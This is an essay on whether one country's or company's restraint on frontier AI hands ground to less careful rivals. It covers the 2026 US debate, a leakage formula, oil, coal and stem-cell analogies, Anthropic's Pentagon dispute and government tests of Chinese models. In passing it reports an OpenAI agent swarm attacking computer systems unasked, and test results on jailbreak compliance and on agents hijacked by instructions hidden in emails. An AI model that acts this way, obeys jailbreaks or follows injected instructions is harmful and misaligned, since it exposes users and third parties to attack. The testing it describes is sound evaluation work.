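# When one country's restraint on risky AI hands ground to less careful rivals

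## The argument and the conditions it depends on

A government or company exercises restraint when it gives up a use of artificial intelligence, or develops the technology more slowly, because it judges the technology too dangerous, and does so without waiting for others to do the same. The most common argument against restraint is that if one country stops, a less careful one will go ahead with fewer precautions, and the world will end up in more danger than before. People have long used this argument about particular applications, such as facial recognition. Since September 2026 it has also been central to a public dispute over whether the United States should slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

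The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that societies should abandon some high-risk technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their unavoidable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit. The usual objection to abandoning any part of AI is that a country that does so only leaves it to others.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument is strongest when its proponents grant that the technology is dangerous. They point out that several countries can build it, so one country's refusal doesn't make it disappear. Customers will go to whoever still offers it, and the remaining suppliers will tend to be those who worried least about accidents and misuse. The country that stopped has then exchanged a smaller danger for a greater one and lost much of its say over how everyone else uses the technology. For the most powerful systems, proponents add that whoever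 builds them first may win a military or economic advantage that nobody can later undo, so even a short delay could have serious consequences.

On 13 September, a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States led China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, took a softer line the same day, saying he wanted "some guardrails" but none that would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump repeated his slogan in a post on 21 September and then, in a speech at the United Nations, rejected any "globalist scheme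 to control" AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

Technology executives and investors had made this argument before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told Trump that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already named Chinese global dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation. Both men had money in the industry that regulation would slow, which is a good reason to check their premises but does not make those premises false.

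Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the slowdown that Trump rejects but shares Trump's worry about China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which he feared could outrun human understanding and control, and a swarm of AI agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Yet he also wrote that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thinks companies in democratic countries can use the American lead to slow down for safety. If they slow down by more than the lead, however, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he regards as a serious national security risk. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, sets out this part of his position. While slowing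 down, Amodei would also extend the lead by restricting chip sales to China, stopping chip smuggling and guarding against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

By November, Amodei still opposed a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His company, Anthropic, takes the same view in its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, where it states that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

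In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory for Amodei to ask China to cooperate on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an obvious interest in the matter, but Xiang's point has some force. A country has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects its rival to use the slowdown to lock in an advantage.

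The most direct reply to Trump is that China would not gain ground if America slowed down. A scholar writing in The Conversation argues that Chinese companies train their models partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the two countries to a speedboat and the water skier behind it, who must slow down when the boat does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China roughly six or seven months behind the United States now, and 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow America's lead. If those figures are even roughly right, the United States partly controls how fast China advances.

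Some critics accept the worry about China but dispute how much follows from it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, takes Amodei to be objecting to a pause that China does not join, and considers that problem manageable because the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the lead is far too short. Amodei had suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no lead could cover. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international agreement. Only if the talks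 failed and China seemed set on racing regardless would he resume, "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Amodei also accepts the constraint of not losing to China, but he and Lifland disagree about how much time safety needs and whether a deal is worth a pause up front.

The argument often answers a different proposal from the one being made. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes a mock dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps refuting a pause by America alone. He says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger as evidence. He is right about those three, but Lifland's plan begins with a pause before any agreement exists, and countries also adopt much ordinary regulation alone. For steps of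 that size, Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety advocates' concrete demands would set the United States back perhaps one or two per cent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power.

### What an actor gives up, and which actor

Restraint can mean either forgoing a use of AI or slowing its development. A forgone use is an application that an actor could deploy but chooses not to. Slowing development means taking longer to build more capable models, however they are later used. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was talking about a use when he warned US senators in 2018 that American companies could fall behind Chinese competitors in facial recognition, while Amodei's essays are about development.

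The difference between restricting the sale or use of AI and slowing its development matters because rivals fill the gap in different ways. If a country bans the sale of a facial recognition system, its customers can buy a foreign one within weeks. If it refuses to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, there are no customers for a rival to take. If a leading country slows development, it stays ahead until a follower catches up, and how long that takes depends on the size of the lead and how much the follower was borrowing. Kumari reports that Amodei regards a ban on certain dangerous uses as one of the narrower forms of cooperation open to rival governments, and a substantial limit on the overall pace of development as much harder to achieve, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

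It also matters whether a country or a company holds back. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a company competes first of all with other American companies. Its customers can easily switch to them, but they work under the same laws and may be about as careful. A country's rivals are foreign, so its customers may find it harder to switch, and the gap in care may be wider. Figures for one case therefore don't apply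 to the other. A government can also bind every company on its territory, which no company can do, and this is one reason Amodei wants his principles in law.

The argument also depends on the size of the restraint. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. Rivals can hardly undo much of a benefit that small, and the delay is equally unlikely to give them a decisive lead.

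### An accounting rule

The counterfactual impact of restraint is the difference between what happens if a country abstains and what would have happened otherwise. The argument therefore holds only if rivals do more because the first country stopped, or do the same things more dangerously. It isn't enough that rivals will do it anyway. If a rival would run the same system on the same scale whatever the first country did, the rival's harm occurs in both cases, and restraint removes the first country's share of the danger without adding danger elsewhere.

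The argument depends on three quantities. The leakage rate, *L*, is the share of the forgone activity that rivals take up because of the restraint, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Relative risk, *k*, is a rival's expected harm per unit of activity divided by the restraining actor's, so *k* = 2 means the rival's activity is twice as dangerous. The reaction term, *R*, is the change in harm from rivals' existing activity as they become more or less careful in response, divided by the harm the restraint prevents at home. If *R* = 0.4, rivals' existing activity becomes more harmful by 40 per cent of the harm prevented at home.

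Call the harm avoided at home *H*. Restraint takes *H* away from the world's total. Rivals pick up a share *L* of the activity at *k* times the danger, which puts back *LkH*. Their existing activity adds or removes *RH*. The change in total harm is therefore

−*H* + *LkH* + *RH*

and dividing by *H* gives the change per unit of harm avoided at home:

***Lk* − 1 + *R***

Restraint has made the world safer if the result is negative and has backfired if it is positive. When rivals' existing conduct does not change, *R* is zero, and restraint backfires only if *L* times *k* exceeds 1.

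Suppose a country bans its firms from selling AI agents that work unsupervised inside clients' computer networks. The firms would have signed 1,000 such contracts in a year, and one in a hundred would have led to a serious break-in or outage, so the ban avoids ten incidents. Half the clients give up the idea and the other half buy from foreign sellers, so *L* is 0.5. If the foreign agents are 1.5 times as dangerous, those 500 contracts cause 7.5 incidents, and the ban reduces the total by 2.5. If they are three times as dangerous, the same contracts cause 15 incidents, and the ban increases the total by five. Even in the first case, the ban could do harm if the foreign sellers, competing for new clients, also cut back on testing for their existing ones. If that caused four more incidents, the ban would increase the total by 1.5.

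| *L* | *k* | *R* | Incidents avoided at home | Incidents added abroad | Change in total harm, as a share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | falls by 25% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 15 | rises by 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 11.5 | rises by 15% |

When *L* is 0.5, the rival must therefore be more than twice as dangerous for restraint to backfire, and when *L* is 0.1, more than ten times as dangerous. If rivals replace everything, any difference in care is enough. The argument sounds so convincing about the first powerful system of its kind because people who make it assume that somebody will certainly build it, so *L* is 1 and the only open question is who. Even then, because no probability exceeds 1, *k* has a ceiling that falls as the technology gets more dangerous in careful hands. If the careful builder has a one in four chance of causing a disaster,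 a reckless builder can be at most four times as dangerous.

*R* can also be negative. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices push others to adopt them, and this would make *R* negative. In his experience, when new employees told the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies took more interest in it. Game-theory models of races, in which competitors trade safety against speed to win a prize, show how *R* can take either sign. Sheehan's water skier shifts the sum in the same direction as a negative *R*, since a follower who loses his tow does less of what he was already doing.

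Under this rule, Trump's position needs a high *L* and a *k* well above 1, or a prize so large that harm per unit of activity hardly matters. Amodei's position amounts to saying that *L* stays low while the lead lasts and rises steeply once it is gone. The scholar in The Conversation argues that an unregulated American industry endangers the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. That makes *H* large, so rivals would have to add a great deal of harm to offset what restraint removes.

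### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only harm. Restraint also gives up whatever good the activity would have done, and for AI that could be a great deal. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A government might find that a ban lowers total harm by a quarter and still reject it because the lost benefits were worth more. Leakage reduces this loss a little, since clients who buy abroad keep some of the benefit.

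The rule also deals poorly with a winner-take-all prize. It treats harm as proportional to activity, so half the activity does half the damage, but Trump and Andreessen have in mind a prize that goes entirely to whoever gets there first. The formula could include the prize if *k* were raised to cover everything a victorious rival might do with its power, but then the entire dispute would depend on one number that nobody can measure. It is better to ask whether the prize exists. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a lead in AI would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He doubts that a marginal advantage in a model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics still matter so much. A proponent can reply that sufficiently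 powerful AI would make those factors unimportant. Bauschard answers that AI that powerful might not stay under American control either.

Finally, the rule adds up harm across the whole world, regardless of who suffers it. Some harm falls only on the country that deploys the system. If a country declines to let AI run its own power grid, it avoids every blackout the AI would have caused, and blackouts in a rival's cities do not affect its citizens. Its restraint makes it safer whatever the values of *L* and *k*, even in the second row of the table, where the world as a whole is worse off. But a pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack crosses borders, so a rival's carelessness can harm the restraining country almost as much as its own carelessness would.

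## Whether rivals fill the gap

The leakage rate, *L*, depends on who wanted the AI system and what they wanted it for. People who argue against restraint usually assume that somebody else will take up whatever a careful country gives up, which means an *L* close to 1. That is about right for some uses of AI and plainly wrong for others.

### Three kinds of use

Many AI systems serve only domestic demand. Suppose a government uses software to flag likely cheats among its own welfare claimants, finds that it accuses thousands of honest families, and switches it off. No foreign government can score those claimants instead, so *L* is zero and the country removes all of the harm, however reckless its neighbours are. The same holds for software that advises a country's judges on bail or assigns its pupils to schools. Something at home will still take the software's place. Caseworkers may judge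 claims by hand again and be just as unfair, or a city may buy its own system after the national ministry drops one. These domestic replacements have nothing to do with foreign rivals, but a government should consider them before it acts.

Other systems, such as coding assistants or agents that run a client's computer network, are sold in an international market. If one country's companies withdraw, some customers buy abroad and others go without, so *L* is between zero and one.

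The effect on rivals is harder to judge for uses whose value lies in being ahead, such as weapons, offensive cyber tools and frontier research. These uses often have no customers who could switch to a rival. If the American army gives up an autonomous drone, China may build more drones because it sees an opening, or fewer because it has less to fear. The country that holds back can also fall behind even if its rival does nothing new, because its advantage depends on the difference between them. How soon this harms it depends on the size of its lead.

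Military officers often describe this pressure as outside their control. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the American army's use of AI to find targets for Ukraine, told the journalist Katrina Manson that "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this" (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book).

One product can belong to more than one of these groups. If a country stops its police from using facial recognition, it affects only domestic demand, but if it stops its companies from exporting the same cameras, foreign makers get some of the orders. Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese competitors applies mostly to exports. It also applies somewhat to a police ban, since a company that loses home customers loses income and experience it could have used abroad, but that effect is indirect and probably much smaller.

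### The leakage rate in a shared market

When a country's companies stop selling something, supply falls and the price rises. The higher price leads rivals to sell more and some buyers to do without. Together, the extra sales and the abandoned purchases equal what the companies used to sell. *L* therefore depends on how strongly rivals respond to price compared with buyers.

Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, *eS*, is the percentage by which rivals' sales grow when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, *eD*, is the percentage by which purchases fall. Suppose that customers buy *Q* units a year, that rivals already supply a share *s* of them, and that the restraining country withdraws a small quantity *x*. If the price rises by a fraction *p*, rivals sell an extra *eS* × *p* × *sQ* units and buyers give up *eD* × *p* × *Q* units. The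 price goes on rising until the two together equal *x*:

*x* = *pQ* (*s* × *eS* + *eD*)

Dividing the rivals' extra sales by *x* gives the leakage rate:

***L* = *s* × *eS* / (*s* × *eS* + *eD*)**

If rivals hold nearly the whole market, *s* is close to 1 and the formula shortens to

***L* ≈ *eS* / (*eS* + *eD*)**

If *eS* = 1 and *eD* = 0.5, then *L* is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the country's companies gave up 1,000 contracts, rivals would sign about 670 of them and the other 330 would go unsigned. Restraint backfires only when *L* times *k* exceeds 1, so in this case rivals would have to be more than 1.5 times as dangerous as the country's companies.

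| Situation | *eS* | *eD* | Rivals' share of the market | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1 | 0.5 | nearly all | 0.67 |
| Rivals cannot expand quickly | 0.2 | 0.5 | nearly all | 0.29 |
| Rivals can expand easily | 2 | 0.5 | nearly all | 0.80 |
| Buyers can easily do without | 1 | 2 | nearly all | 0.33 |
| The restraining country supplies half | 1 | 0.5 | half | 0.50 |

In the first months after a withdrawal, rivals have only the chips and staff they already had, so *eS* is low and most of the gap stays open. After a few years they have built more data centres and *eS* is much higher. Estimates of leakage after six months and after five years can therefore be very different and both be right.

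The formula also works only for small withdrawals. If a country that supplied most of the market pulled out, the price would rise so much that rivals might build an industry they had not thought worthwhile. The formula assumes that buyers don't care whose product they get, which fits oil better than AI. A hospital that trusts one company's model with its patient records may prefer no model to a foreign one, and this lowers *L*. The formula also needs a market with many buyers. A defence ministry that has decided to acquire a capability will pay almost any price for it, so *eD* is close to zero, and *L* is close to 1 if even one other supplier is willing to sell.

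### Oil and coal

Oil trades at a world price, and Norway produces only a small share of it, so the short formula fits reasonably well. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2017) modelled how global emissions change when Norway alone uses less fossil fuel or produces less of it. They then used the cost of each policy to find the cheapest combination. In the discussion-paper version, they conclude that most of the reduction should come from pumping less Norwegian oil.

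That result could not hold if *L* were 1, meaning that foreign producers replaced every barrel. Norway would lose the income and the world would burn just as much oil, so no sensible plan would include the cut. The model therefore implies that foreign producers replace only part of the lost oil, leaving a large enough reduction to justify the cost.

Norway could instead cut its own oil use, but the price would then fall and people elsewhere would burn a little more. With the elasticities of the worked example, foreigners would burn a third of the oil that Norwegians stopped using, whereas foreign producers would replace two-thirds of the oil that Norway stopped producing. For a small country, these two shares always add up to 1, so where rival producers respond strongly to price, a government does better to restrict what its people buy than what its companies sell. The same would apply to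 an AI service with a single world price, although few AI services come close to having one.

Oil is also an easier case than AI because most of its carbon comes from burning it, and a barrel releases about the same amount wherever it was pumped. So *k* is near 1, and a cut helps as long as other producers don't replace all of it. Opponents of AI restraint believe *k* is much higher for AI.

Mining companies have made the same argument in court. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Preston of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales refused permission for an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill. The developer had argued that the emissions would happen anyway because mines would open in countries with lower environmental standards, so it was claiming both a high *L* and a *k* above 1. According to Mondaq, Preston relied on Dutch and American cases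 in rejecting this. His main reason was that the alternative mines were hypothetical while the harm from this one was certain, as Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* explains.

Another part of his reasoning is hard to reconcile with this. The developer said that steelmakers needed its coal, and Preston answered that other Australian mines, existing or already approved, could meet the demand. If those mines would have replaced all the missing coal, refusing this one would have saved no emissions from burning it. The two findings are compatible only if other mines could supply enough for steel without replacing every tonne, which is roughly what the formula predicts when buyers respond to price at all.

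Other courts have accepted versions of this argument. Environmental Law Australia, which calls it the "Drug Dealers Defence", lists earlier examples from the federal government, the Federal Court and Queensland courts, including the cases over the Carmichael mine. None of these judges measured leakage. Preston's ruling shows that a developer who wants to rely on leakage may have to prove it, and it seems fair to ask the same of AI companies.

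### Stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still do other work with private or state money, so the policy was a partial restraint by the largest funder. People warned that the science would move abroad.

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, tested this by collecting the papers in which researchers used or derived such cells, from the first in November 1998 to the end of 2004. American researchers published a third of the papers in 2002 but only about a quarter in 2004, the Progress Educational Trust reported at the time. McCormick said there was a gap between American groups and the rest.

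A falling share is weak evidence of leakage, though, because the total number of papers rose a great deal over the same two years. If it rose by more than a third, American researchers published more papers in 2004 than in 2002 even as their share fell from a third to a quarter. Foreign laboratories may have expanded because the field was new and exciting, and might have done so under any American policy. Measuring *L* requires an estimate of how much they would have published without the funding limits. The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Spin* (2006) described the paper's reception as full of spin.

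Furman, Murray and Stern found that the 2001 policy's effect on American research, relative to the rest of the world, weakened in the later years of their sample. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues did not decline in the long run. They attribute this partly to scientists changing how they worked in response to the policy. When an American researcher joins a foreign team, some of the work stays in American hands, but the research that the government declined to fund continues. This helps a country that wants to stay at the front of the field, but it is leakage if the country wanted less of the research done.

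Later counts disagree about what followed. *The race is on*, a study of papers from 2008 to 2010, found that American publication slowed relative to other countries and then fell in the final year. Others who counted papers from 2007 to 2011 found the American share almost unchanged. Because these results differ so much, I would not put a number on *L* for stem cells, and the fall from a third to a quarter does not prove that restraint hands a field to rivals.

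### Project Maven after Google

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in April 2017, that initially used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on it through another contractor. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives played the work down as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, some resigned, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms.

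AI News (2019) reported that the data company Palantir had taken up Google's Maven contract, while Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* named Microsoft and Amazon as the successors. Kraus's account suggests that the companies did different jobs. Microsoft was already helping Maven before Google left. Palantir began work in 2018 on the platform that displays Maven's findings to soldiers, which was separate from the recognition software. Its prototype became the Maven Smart System that the armed forces use today. Palantir's $91.2 million Maven contract began on 29 September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.

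Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. The closest thing to a real gap therefore came from Apple's purchase, more than a year after the protest.

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, a Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if nobody had held up the effort to put AI on drone cameras, and he blamed Google's resistance. He had an obvious interest in the programme, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. But if he was right about the delay, replacing Google took longer than the headlines suggested.

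In the long run, other companies replaced Google on Maven almost completely. By 2022 an American army corps was using Maven to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day, well beyond labelling objects in drone video. Outsiders can't easily compare the terms that Google's successors accepted, because the programme's budget is classified and the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests. It is also unclear whether Google's exit caused the expansion, since the Pentagon wanted more from Maven from the start.

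### What Anthropic's rivals signed

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon moved faster and is better documented. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In negotiations over the use of its model, Claude, Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models too unreliable, and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes and was asking for the same terms from everyone. The University of Oxford reports that a memorandum called for an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts within 180 days, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of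 imperfect alignment".

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract within hours, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed four days earlier to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies for its classified systems, and Anthropic was not among them.

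Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI said its Pentagon contract was safer than Anthropic's. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal. After employees and customers protested, he called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

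Google signed about two months later and seems to have accepted less protection. Its agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it. Google, which had earlier left Maven, had by then dropped its 2018 promise on weapons and was helping to fill another company's place.

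The Pentagon signed a contract in hours but took about seven months to replace Anthropic's software. Hegseth had set a deadline of late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An official told the BBC on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael's account is hard to reconcile with theirs, and he had reason to present the change as quick and painless.

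He also said that soldiers on Maven liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that he could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the difference on the department's portal, which did not let him build agents or connect the models to his email, so his complaint is weak evidence of how good the models are.

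In one sense, rivals filled the gap almost completely, because they took over work that Anthropic had been willing to do, such as sorting intelligence. The Pentagon would not buy Claude with two uses excluded, so Anthropic lost its uncontroversial military work along with the disputed uses. Under the accounting rule, all of that work counts as activity that moved.

It is much less clear whether rivals have taken up the two uses that Anthropic refused. The department said it had no intention of using Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside something like a drone. The replacement contracts permit these uses, so the Pentagon may turn to them later with better models. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said in November that Anthropic's terms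 also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, there was more for rivals to take up.

The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, so some of the company's other customers had to stop using them too, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. After Trump's order, the health department also began moving a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration from Claude to Google's Gemini, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. Still, government use outside the Pentagon seems to have grown. Anthropic says that weekly users of its government product have increased about eightfold since February, but nobody has independently verified this, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic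 expands US government AI deal*. The health department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, saying that only Claude met its needs, although a procurement scholar told FedScoop that the department probably just wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. Anthropic is still fighting the Pentagon in court. A California judge ruled against one version of the designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another on 25 September.

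Google and Anthropic each acted alone, and each faced a determined buyer that could turn to other American suppliers. That is close to the worst case for restraint, so neither example is much evidence of what would happen if the United States held back all its companies at once.

### Where the revenue of American labs would go

If every American lab slowed down together, the obvious alternative for dissatisfied customers would be a Chinese lab. ChinaTalk accepts that American labs would lose revenue but concludes that it "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs". It considers two ways of slowing down, limiting the computing power or automated research that companies can use and making them hold new models back for longer before release.

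Neither would take existing models off the market. A customer would choose between the American model it already uses and a Chinese one that, according to ChinaTalk's figures, is still months behind. Customers who would accept a weaker model to save money could have switched already. Those who pay more for the best model have little reason to leave until a Chinese company offers a better one, so the revenue at risk depends on how long the American lead lasts.

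Chinese companies would also need the capacity to serve new customers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. A shortage of chips means a low *eS* in the formula, because rivals without spare computing power can't sell much more when the price rises.

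A weakness in this reasoning is that several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A company in Ohio can run such a model on American machines, so China's shortage of chips matters much less. This still counts as leakage under the accounting rule, since a customer has moved to a rival's model and any harm the model does depends on how carefully the rival built it. It matters less for the race, because the money goes largely to whoever owns the machines, and the developer may earn nothing to spend on its next model.

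Some of the revenue would go to neither American nor Chinese labs. A company waiting for a model that could handle its accounts without supervision, for example, would keep its accountants for another year.

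## How much more careful the restraining actor is

In the worked example of a shared market, where rivals replaced about two-thirds of what a country gave up, restraint backfired only if the rivals were more than 1.5 times as dangerous as the country's own companies. There is real evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, but it is patchy, and much of it measures something other than harm. People who argue against restraint usually assume that these developers are well past the 1.5 threshold.

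### What relative risk measures

The relative risk, *k*, compares harm, so good intentions affect it only if they prevent harm. A company can publish an excellent safety policy and still let an attacker in. A careless company with a weak model may do less damage than a careful one with a powerful model, in which case *k* is below 1.

In the earlier example, a ban on 1,000 contracts for unsupervised AI agents avoids ten incidents at home. If foreign sellers sign 670 of those contracts and are 1.3 times as dangerous, they cause 8.7 incidents and the ban still helps a little. If they are twice as dangerous, they cause 13.4 and the ban backfires. It is therefore not enough for an opponent of the ban to show that foreign sellers are somewhat less careful, and few of the available measurements could distinguish a ratio of 1.3 from a ratio of 2.

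*k* is also an average over everyone who takes up the work. If half the lost contracts went to domestic competitors who were just as careful, and half to foreign ones three times as dangerous, *k* would be 2.

### American tests of Chinese models

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, in an article whose author wanted the United States to hold back China's developers. The reports' results are more mixed than the article's description of Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak."

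In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but that it was much worse at them than the best American models. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

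UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker can therefore choose between a weaker model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse. These results don't show which would do more damage.

A week or two earlier, CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, both when testers made them directly and when they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. It never refused the ten tasks that asked for working attack code without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often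 than American ones.

CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, by hiding hostile instructions in the emails and documents it handled. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked, but attacks developed by CAISI's own software eventually did. GLM-5.2 withstood these longer than other Chinese models did, though not as long as the American ones.

CAISI tested the Chinese models on its own servers but the American ones through their developers' services, with the filters that ordinary users get. Its results therefore would not reflect any filters on Z.ai's own service. But Z.ai publishes the model's weights, so anybody can run the model without filters and can also remove its training to refuse. For this reason, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

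The best reason to think *k* is above 1 for deliberate misuse is probably that some rivals release their models' weights, and it doesn't depend on how conscientious any company is. An American company that catches a criminal using its best model can close the account, but Z.ai can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The difference doesn't follow national borders exactly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral released the weights of their best models, while Alibaba, like the American companies, kept its best model closed.

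The widest gap comes from an older test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

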